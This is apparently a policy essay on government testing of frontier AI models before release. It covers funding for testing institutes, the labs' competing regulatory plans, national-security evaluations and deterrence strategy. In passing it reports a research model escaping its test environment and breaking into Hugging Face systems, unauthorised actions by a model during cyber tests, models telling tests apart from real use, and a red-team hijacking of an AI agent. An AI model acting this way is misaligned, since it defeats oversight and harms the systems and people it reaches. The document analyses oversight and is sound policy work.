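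More than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which sets out what scientists should study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has chapters on assessing risk and on building trustworthy systems, with sections on evaluations, loss of control and secure facilities for testing. Staff from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office contributed to the 2026 edition. They can agree that a problem needs research without agreeing that a regulator should block releases until it is solved.

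The International AI Safety Report has the broadest official backing but makes no policy recommendations. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the series, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition and had full control over its content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). They include Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue for treating AI as a normal technology. People who disagree this widely about policy can still endorse a summary of the evidence, so it would be wrong to cite their participation as support for licensing.

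The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. It also found that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies decided for themselves to treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, much as they would have to if release were conditional on testing.

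In one survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 98% agreed that labs developing advanced AI should have outsiders audit and attack their models. The question was about what labs should do, so a respondent could agree without wanting the state to stop a lab that refused.

### Paying for the testers

In 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had a budget of $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had $6.7 billion, 670 times as much. This comparison comes from the University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), though people sometimes attribute it to the paper. The paper, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, asks for far more money and talent than almost any existing plan would provide, but gives no figures for either agency.

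The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because the FDA also regulates food and oversees a vast number of products, while testing as a condition of release would cover a handful of AI models. But the gap has widened slightly since then. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The FDA's total for 2026 was $7.069 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*, so its budget was about 707 times CAISI's.

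A bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 would double CAISI's budget to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

A release authority could also raise money by charging developers fees, as the FDA does with companies. Nearly all the growth in the FDA's budget since 2021 has come from such fees. However, charging developers would make the authority's income depend on the companies it was supposed to judge.

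The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The director who took over in the spring had resigned after a few months. Officials had also asked the center to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared political interference with its findings. CAISI's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

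An institute in this condition can advise a government, but it would struggle to review a large developer's safety case. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator with too little expertise may come to depend on the industry it regulates. They suggest moving staff between roles and making officials wait before taking jobs with regulated companies.

### Objections and replies

Small developers could find a licence too expensive, and large companies might welcome that. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggest subsidies to help smaller firms comply. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues would spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research, and focus regulation on the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers.

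That exemption works only while dangerous models are expensive to train. According to the *Science* paper, chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective each year and training algorithms 2.5 times as efficient, so the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of about 3.5 a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost roughly $670,000 after four years. If the gate used a fixed compute threshold, the later model would fall below it. If it used a capability threshold, a small company would have to write a safety case. Over time, the authority will find it hard to both protect small developers and cover every dangerous model.

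Requiring tests before release would also delay useful products, and badly designed rules could slow safety research itself. Anderljung and colleagues warn that governments could fix the wrong rules in place by acting too early, and recommend developing standards first. In the Oxford press release, Russell called the complaint that regulation stifles innovation ridiculous and remarked that sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies. Frank Hutter, another co-author, argued there that the right rules would give companies a financial reason to move resources into safety. Neither said how long a decision would take. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want regulators with the authority to act swiftly but set no deadline. Because the burden of proof would be on the developer, an overworked regulator could block a model just by not reviewing it.

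The lack of an agreed pass mark is a harder objection to answer. Anderljung and colleagues admitted in 2023 that the field had no robust, comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities, and that their own definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law. They treat standards and expert staff as preconditions for strict enforcement. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want governments to set the limits on risk and allow wide margins for error. That is a reasonable stopgap, but a limit is of little use if two competent testers can disagree about whether the same model exceeds it. Evaluation methods were still on the Singapore list of research priorities in July 2026.

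The largest gap in release testing is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A testing requirement can stop a domestic developer from publishing such a model, but once the model is public, regulators cannot withdraw it or enforce the conditions of its release, and users can remove its safeguards. The decision before release therefore matters more, and Hutter would keep barriers low only for less capable open models.

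A national regulator has no authority over what foreign developers publish. The IDAIS scientists propose to address this with shared red lines, an international body to coordinate standards, and restrictions on market access. Restricting access would put pressure on a company that wants to sell its services abroad, but would have little effect on one that posts a model online for free, because people in the closed market could still download it.

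## Frontier labs: why developers ask for a government tester

When the White House invited ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for a government body that would test their models. The Trump administration had just taken office, and it was unclear whether it would keep the existing federal AI testing institute, now called CAISI.

OpenAI's head of global affairs proposed a voluntary arrangement with a single "front door" to the federal government, under the Commerce Department and perhaps based on the existing institute (Lehane, 2025). Its staff would test models on secure federal premises, compare American systems with foreign ones, and give companies classified intelligence about threats. Participating companies would get an easier route to government contracts, confidentiality for what they shared, protection from liability, and exemption from state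 rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year.

Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the institute and to have NIST develop national-security tests with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It was already willing to accept compulsory testing if evidence showed that AI posed critical national-security risks, but the government first needed the means to gather and judge such evidence. One of its examples was DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model that answered most questions about making biological weapons in Anthropic's tests, even when the questioner was clearly malicious. Agreements with American labs would not give officials access to such a model before its release, so they would need to be able to test it quickly afterwards.

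Google asked the federal government to override what it called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, TechTarget reported. In its *FMF Response AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described the science of AI safety and security as nascent and asked the United States to keep investing in it. The forum's members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could agree on that request whatever they thought about government control of releases.

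### What a lab gains from being tested

Governments have knowledge that the labs lack. To stop its model from helping someone build a nuclear weapon, a company has to know which answers would be useful, and much of that information is secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, on a classifier, a program that recognises dangerous conversations. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company already uses the classifier on conversations with its model Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for government testers to have classified computers so that the testers can use secret material.

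Outside testers also find flaws that a company has missed. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security weaknesses. Its testers first thought the product's other defences made the weaknesses useless to an attacker, but then combined the weaknesses with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had seen the agent early but attacked the released version, which customers were already using.

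Anthropic published a similar account on the same day. CAISI and AISI had tested several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. One of their attacks led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing the single weakness, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both companies chose what to publish, and neither has much reason to disclose a flaw it could not fix. Even so, the accounts are good evidence that government testers can find serious problems a well-funded lab has missed.

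A federal tester could also spare companies from dealing with many separate state authorities. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. This is plausible for tests involving weapons secrets, but it is a weaker argument for overriding state laws on matters such as published safety plans, which a state can enforce without access to secrets.

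Competition also gives the labs a reason to want a common testing requirement, which reduces the risk that a company that delays a model for testing will lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI also wants to bar federal agencies from using frontier models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, so a competitor that avoided testing would lose its government customers.

Testing may also offer developers some protection from blame. OpenAI openly asked for legal protection in 2025, but by June 2026 it opposed "blanket safe harbors", and Anthropic wanted companies to remain liable even if they had followed the federal rules. Even without legal protection, a company could point out after an accident that government experts had examined its model, though this would persuade few people who thought the company had controlled the examination.

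### Whether a bad result can stop a release

OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed plans in June 2026 that disagree about what should happen when a test goes badly. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The evaluation would be compulsory once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, but its conclusions would be advisory. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that a government agency be able to block or deter dangerous releases, and offers several ways to do it.

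| Question | OpenAI's plan | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | CAISI before release; private assessors certified by CAISI at intervals | The developer and at least one independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later |
| Which developers? | Those with the most capable models | Those that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
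| What follows a bad result? | CAISI recommends changes; the developer decides, and publishes the findings and its response | The agency can seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use |
| What happens to state laws? | Federal law replaces those covering the same frontier risks | They stay unless federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals, and even then federal law replaces little |

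OpenAI's plan gives the government a strong tester with no power over releases, while Anthropic's gives the government more power but relies at first on outside testers. One of Anthropic's optional safeguards would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency could act only on certain violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Another optional safeguard would require the agency to ask a court to impose any penalty.

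Anthropic's plan is also milder than the licences some scientists propose, because a developer would not need permission for each release. Its ban would cover a company's further models until it corrects the violation. For a model already on the market, the agency could seek a fine or, in extreme cases, restrictions on its use. These penalties might deter reckless releases, but they would not necessarily prevent the first one.

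*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed critique from the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows OpenAI's title, treats CAISI's inability to block a release as the central question. OpenAI's proposed deadline matters almost as much. If CAISI did not finish testing in time, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. An overworked tester could therefore let a dangerous model through, which is a real possibility given CAISI's small budget, although OpenAI would delay the requirement until the center was ready. Under the rule that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues prefer, an overworked regulator could instead hold up a safe model.

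Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* instead proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" modelled on existing self-regulatory bodies, including some that state supreme courts oversee. Such bodies can often discipline their members, so this one need not be purely advisory. But the industry would have more influence over its rules than over those of an ordinary government regulator.

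### Changes after the middle of 2026

OpenAI announced in early June that it would comply with President Trump's voluntary order on early access to models, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. About a week later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month that the government should have the power to block or reverse releases when outside assessors found unacceptable risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

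Anthropic still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. In a statement quoted in Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, it complained that the order did not meet this standard. Lawfare published a similar argument, that Congress would have to provide proper standards if the government meant to switch models on and off.

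OpenAI's position changed more. In July one of its research models escaped its isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) then asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before adjourning. He endorsed four more California bills and said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because AI capabilities had recently jumped. He also wanted governments to agree on when AI development should slow or stop. This went well beyond the voluntary testing he had proposed in March 2025.

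This change was smaller than it may seem. OpenAI had already proposed compulsory evaluations in June, before the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the September request as including "pre-deployment evaluation gates". But Lehane referred Congress to the June plan, under which CAISI could not keep a model from being deployed. In October, OpenAI promised concrete proposals on controlling the pace of development, including a role for government, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

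OpenAI described its internal procedures in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that an internal advisory group can examine these decisions and that a board committee oversees them. Outside parties also test the most capable models before release. OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence falls short of its standards, but OpenAI makes that decision itself.

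A compulsory test before public release would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, because it was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. OpenAI's June plan partly addresses this gap with regular outside assessments of how labs use their most capable models internally. The company has since begun a trial with four private organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors work inside OpenAI under rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

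### Do the labs want a tester they can influence?

A sceptic could read these requests as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. Testers who depend on voluntary access have a reason not to offend the companies that grant it. Staff might also move between the labs and government. OpenAI wants experienced AI researchers to take temporary government posts, and many of them work at frontier labs. An official who hopes to return to a lab may hesitate to embarrass it.

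A lab can have a great deal of control over voluntary testing. Anthropic declined to let AISI examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which drew on a Financial Times report from September 2026. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, most of them by the previous model, Mythos 5.

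This sequence looks bad but does not prove retaliation. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after the incident, and was allowing only selected American organisations to use Mythos 5.1. That restriction cannot fully explain the decision, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though it was restricted in the same way. Whatever the reason, AISI lost its chance to influence the safeguards before launch and had no power to insist on testing the model.

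OpenAI's 2025 submission fits the charge of capture quite well, because it combined optional testing with relief from liability and state laws. The 2026 plans fit it less well. OpenAI now wants CAISI to have permanent legal status, more money and a director who reports to a senior cabinet-level official. A company that wanted an incompetent tester would be unlikely to ask for this, though it might want a competent one that could not overrule it. Anthropic goes further by accepting that a government should be able to punish a lab or restrict its models. Both companies would make evaluation compulsory, so labs could no longer exclude a tester.

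The labs can reply that no government could test unreleased models properly without their help. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, the company supplied unfinished safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to AISI's results. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Testers with only the finished product would have found it much harder to tell which safeguard had failed.

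This is a good argument for cooperation, but it doesn't follow that companies should be free to refuse. Anthropic's own framework would require developers to give evaluators their most capable models, unredacted risk reports and reasonable answers to questions. Weekly meetings and custom-built test versions would be harder to secure by law, and a lab might offer less of this help to a tester whose findings could force it to withdraw a product. After Anthropic had to withdraw its models, an unnamed legal expert asked in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* why a lab that thought government tests were inaccurate would want to keep cooperating.

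Some of the risk of capture would remain even if access were compulsory. Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It would also have evaluators disclose their financial ties, and suggests shared industry funding and cooling-off periods between jobs. Anthropic designed these rules mainly for private evaluators, but disclosure and cooling-off periods would make as much sense for government testers. But a long cooling-off period would discourage the short-term recruits that OpenAI wants CAISI to hire.

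## National-security plans: testing as threat assessment

Anthropic would let the government restrict its models, but it also argues that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. National-security strategists who share this aim want to use tests to learn what an attacker could do with America's own models, how far America's rivals lag behind, and whether foreign models carry hidden risks for their users.

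Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for a race in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and predicted that the US government would have its own project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that every month of lead also matters for safety. Once AI starts to improve AI rapidly, a country with a comfortable lead has room for some mistakes, but two countries in a close race will each abandon caution for fear that the other will win. If he is right, officials need to know how large the lead is to judge how careful they can be.

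The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which its signatories call a "roadmap to victory", gives a different reason to test. American models are the most capable, so adversaries' models will probably soon pose the same risks that testers find in American ones. If testers discover in March that an American model can break into hospital networks unaided, and rivals are eight months behind, hospitals have until about November to repair their defences. The warning time is as long as the American lead, so it shrinks as rivals catch up.

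This part of the plan pleased people who do not see AI mainly as a race. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) puts the section on national-security evaluations first among the recommendations that excited Bullock's colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group.

### Testing what an enemy might build

American models are a good guide to rivals' models only if rivals build similar ones. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, warn that a hostile state might take a very different approach from any company in the free world. They want governments to assess two threats: the worst people in the world using the most advanced possible models, and losing control of a highly capable model. Their co-authors are Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, a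 policy research organisation.

National-security plans distinguish the safety of a company's product from the danger of what an enemy could make. Product testers examine the model as the company trained it and try to get past its safeguards. To assess what an enemy could make, testers would have to go further and create dangerous abilities themselves.

For example, officials might fear that a rival is training a model to attack power stations. Testers could take a leading American model, remove its safeguards, and train it further on technical records that only the government holds. If the model became much better at such attacks, engineers would learn which weaknesses to fix. The testers would also learn what data, equipment and specialists such a project needs, and intelligence officers could watch for signs that a rival was acquiring them. Zelikow and colleagues compare this work to vaccine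 research, in which scientists handle the pathogens they hope to protect people against.

A government doing this would own some of the most dangerous models in existence. Zelikow and colleagues call the work "morally challenging" and want the government to regulate how safely and securely it is done. They think companies would have to do most of the work, since no public body could match their money, staff and computers.

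They would keep the testers out of regulation. They think testers can describe a risk, but democratic governments should weigh it against a product's benefits. CAISI and AISI could still influence companies through the courts, because a judge deciding whether a developer had been careless might rely on an institute's findings.

### Why deterrence depends on seeing the other side's projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that the United States compete with China but not try to dominate the world by getting superintelligence first. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. Schmidt also co-wrote the Hoover Institution paper on hostile AI.

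"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that an attempt to monopolize superintelligence would provoke sabotage. If the United States came close to building it, China would be in danger whether the Americans controlled it or lost control of it. China would therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeded, and the United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese one. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

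A state could start with spying and move on to secret sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, bomb the site. Large data centres are hard to protect, and putting one underground could make construction take three to five times as long. If each government expects the other to attack in time, neither should attempt a monopoly.

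This reasoning depends on each government knowing how advanced the other's projects are. A government that knows too little might let a dangerous project finish, or might bomb a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. Deterrence also fails if a government believes it can hide its project.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect most of this knowledge to come from espionage. They think a single unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. In a more speculative version of these inspections, an AI inspector would examine the code and commands at a site and report only whether anyone was building a destabilising model there, so human inspectors would not learn the owner's secrets.

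Capability evaluations are almost absent from this part of the strategy. It proposes measuring deterrence by the number of critical software flaws through which a state could disable a major AI project. The strategy proposes tests mainly for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. These would measure how many attempts it takes to defeat a model's safeguards, how quickly a company notices a tester abusing its service, and whether amateurs in a controlled trial can make powerful biological or cyber weapons.

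The project that other states would most want to stop might never produce a public model. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human involvement. If this made progress ten times faster, a decade of development would take one year. A public model three months behind the developer's private one would then be as outdated as one 30 months behind at today's pace.

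Barnett and Scher of MIRI warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that such visibility may not last. It is probably high now because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Deterrence also requires security at AI companies to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to spy on and sabotage the work. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They recommend protection against well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but consider protection against a superpower implausible and likely to raise tensions.

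Better protection could also make any attack more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is fairly sympathetic to deterrence because, unlike a race, it would slow both sides down. But if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, and the resulting standoff would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence would also probably only delay advanced AI.

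### How much can testers learn without spies?

Testing released models gives only part of the gap between two countries. Let *R* be the gap in months between their public models. Let *a* be how many months the American labs' private models are ahead of their public ones, and *b* the same figure for the rival. If both countries advance at a steady pace, the real gap is

*G* = *R* + *a* − *b*

Suppose the best Chinese public model matches an American one from eight months earlier. If American labs' private models are three months ahead of their public ones and Chinese labs' are six months ahead, the real gap is 8 + 3 − 6 = 5 months. If the Chinese labs' private models are instead twelve months ahead, China leads by a month.

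Testers can estimate *R* well, especially when Chinese companies publish open-weight models. American companies can reveal *a* by giving the government early access. The US government can't measure *b* by testing a public model, so that figure has to come from intelligence work or an inspection.

Even a perfect comparison of models would not show how many copies each country can run. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend increasingly on how many advanced chips a country has, since a capable AI system can do the work of more people when it runs on more chips. Customs records, satellite pictures and chip tracking would reveal more about the number of chips than a model's test score would.

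The White House plan asks for intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects and names CAISI as a partner in that work, alongside the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and two White House offices. Technical staff could help intelligence officers judge whether a stolen result was impressive, or what a particular training method might achieve. The plan also asks the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how widely American and rival national-security agencies use AI, because a country can have an excellent model and make little use of it.

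### CAISI's mandate since October 2024

President Biden gave the institute a formal role in national security before the Trump administration renamed it. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) made it the main government contact for companies that volunteered models for testing. The institute was to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for "system autonomy", a model's ability to act on its own. Where appropriate, it would also test for threats to civil rights and privacy.

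Other agencies were to do the secret work. According to Lawfare, the National Security Agency would focus on cyber threats, the Energy Department on nuclear and radiological ones, and the Department of Homeland Security on chemical and biological ones. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) explains that the institute's tests did not cover the government's own national-security AI, which had separate rules.

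Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the institute's tasks when he renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The House Science Committee (2026) lists evaluations of American and adversary systems among the new tasks. In July 2025, the Action Plan called for CAISI to assess foreign models, their adoption and the state of international competition. NIST still describes CAISI's mandate in nearly the same words.

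| Subject | Memorandum of October 2024 | Mandate in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Voluntary, unclassified tests before release | Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations |
| AI acting on its own | Named as a subject for testing | Not named |
| Civil rights, bias and privacy | Tests where appropriate | Not named |
| Rival models and their adoption | Not among the institute's testing tasks | CAISI leads |
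| Backdoors and foreign influence | Not among the institute's testing tasks | CAISI leads |
| Rules in other countries | The United States should build a stable international framework | CAISI should help resist burdensome rules on American technology |

The first item in CAISI's current mandate is to help write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help companies develop voluntary standards. Companies could use this work even if their country were not in an AI race.

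The second item covers unclassified tests for national-security risks. CAISI must focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is open-ended, but it matters that it no longer includes autonomy. According to Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security and Trustworthiness*, early tests under the 2024 memorandum were to examine whether a model could automate the development of other models. Hendrycks and colleagues count fully autonomous AI research among the three abilities that should guide policy, along with sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology.

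Under the third item, CAISI compares American and rival systems and studies how widely people use the foreign ones. Adoption matters because even a weak foreign model can become a security problem if thousands of companies build products on it. If nobody uses a very capable model, it is mainly evidence of its maker's ability. Testing a model doesn't show how widely it is used, so testers also need download figures, sales records or surveys.

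The fourth item is the search for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors in adversaries' models. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, a programming assistant might write sound code for most customers but insert a flaw when a request mentions a certain defence contractor. Testers can try obvious triggers, but they cannot try them all. If the trigger is a sequence of five word fragments and the model recognises 100,000 fragments, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers. Because a search that finds no backdoor proves little, an informant at the company that built the model could be more useful than further testing.

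Political influence is easier to test, because testers can ask several models the same questions in English and Chinese and compare the answers. The Action Plan asks CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Such a test can reveal a slant but not whether anyone intended it, since a model may have picked it up from censored training text.

The fifth item requires CAISI to develop and run evaluations with other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence services. Zelikow and colleagues supported leaving a civilian institute in charge of such work, partly to make cooperation with allies easier. Secrecy laws written for weapons could otherwise stop American testers from sharing results with British ones.

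The sixth item gives CAISI a job other than testing. It must represent American interests abroad, guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. A foreign official reading CAISI's criticism of a Chinese model will know that CAISI also promotes American standards. The criticism may still be correct, but CAISI will have to publish enough of its methods for others to check.

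### What would make the strategists slow down?

People who want to win an AI race and people who want to halt AI could order the same test and respond to the result in opposite ways. Suppose CAISI found that a new model could do AI research without human help. Under MIRI's draft treaty, officials could use the result to tighten the limits on training. Officials trying to win a race would be more likely to guard the model against theft, secure more chips for its developer, and look for signs that China had reached the same point.

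The Action Plan identifies no test result that should slow American development. It leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer, and uses the findings to prepare defences. This fits its aims, since treating falling behind as the main danger gives little reason to stop the leading companies.

Aschenbrenner's case for slowing down depends at least as much on the size of the United States' lead as on the model's behaviour. He accepts that efforts to keep AI under control could fail catastrophically during rapid progress, so a worrying test result would be a good reason to slow down if the United States were far ahead. His argument gives much less support for slowing down over the same result in a close race.

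Zelikow and colleagues would let a test result stop the release of an open-weight frontier model, and would presume against release if there had been no independent evaluation. They also want governments to have a "playbook" ready for when AI begins to improve itself meaningfully, which they wrote in December 2024 could happen in 2025. The playbook would help officials decide whether to take extraordinary measures to secure the most advanced models. Such measures could protect a project without slowing it. They take no position on whether governments should push towards AI that surpasses people at most mental work.

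Hendrycks and colleagues are the most willing to restrict AI, although they reject a voluntary moratorium. They think the major powers would not pause if a test showed that a model could hack or operate on its own, because armed forces want those abilities. They favour compulsory government tests of safeguards but would not require a licence, and they would make developers partly liable by default if someone used their systems to cause serious harm. They would also ban publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist.

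*Superintelligence Strategy* advises against an intelligence recursion for now. It would accept a slow one later, under international supervision, if relations between the great powers had improved and everyone insisted on a very low risk. Its benchmark for that risk comes from the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

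Testing could not establish such a low risk for AI. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below three in a million, testers would need about a million independent trials without a failure. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can repeat large-scale tests of a recursion's later stages without risking disaster. AI researchers also have no theory from which to calculate the danger, as the physicists could from known physics.

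### Can measuring the gap make a race worse?

Critics of racing have good reason to worry about how officials will use these measurements. Suppose that hurrying raises a country's chance of winning by *w* and the risk of losing control of its AI by *r*. Let *H* be the harm of a rival's victory and *C* the harm of losing control. An official who accepts these terms will hurry when *wH* is greater than *rC*, which means when

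*r* < *wH* / *C*

An official might think a rival's victory would be half as bad as losing control of AI. If hurrying in a close race raised the chance of winning by 40 percentage points, that official would accept up to 20 points of added risk of losing control. With a long lead, hurrying might raise the chance of winning by only two points, and the limit would fall to one point. A report that China is catching up can therefore make officials accept a much larger danger, even if it contains no new evidence about safety. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a race could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

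A report that the United States has a long lead might calm US officials but would alarm Chinese officials, who could make the same calculation from the other side. It might also tempt Americans to try for a monopoly, an attempt that Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and loss of control as high for a US national project.

Competition also distracts from the question of how much risk people should accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear systems, for which the first Cold War risk analyses set accepted limits. Governments have not agreed on such limits for AI, and the paper calls for democratic deliberation about them. Comparing American and Chinese models cannot replace them, because both countries' models could be too dangerous.

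But refusing to measure the American lead would not remove the fear that drives a race. In the late 1950s, many American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead, which weakened the case for hurrying. Barnett and Scher, who favour an eventual halt, also include measuring the American lead in their research agenda. Measuring is riskiest when officials treat the gap between public models as the whole gap, or publish it without an equally prominent account of how well anyone can control those models.

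## Diffusion plans: measurement without release approval

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks a country's power depends less on leading in a new technology than on how widely the technology spreads through its economy. Strategists who want to win a race mostly compare countries by their best models instead. Much of Ding's evidence is historical. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States was the country that overtook Britain. It put new machine tools to work across far more industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. If Ding is right, an eight-month lead in models may matter less than how many hospitals, factories and offices can use a model well.

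Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, also influenced the best-known diffusion plan, as dkalish notes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out that plan in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic new policies.

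### Why use matters more than the model

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what a model can do, the products that companies build on it, and how people adopt those products. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives programming as an example. Language models can write code, a code editor with AI built in is a product, and early adoption begins when individuals use it to make simple apps. Each step can take years. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the production line.

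A system can also do well in tests and fail in use. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

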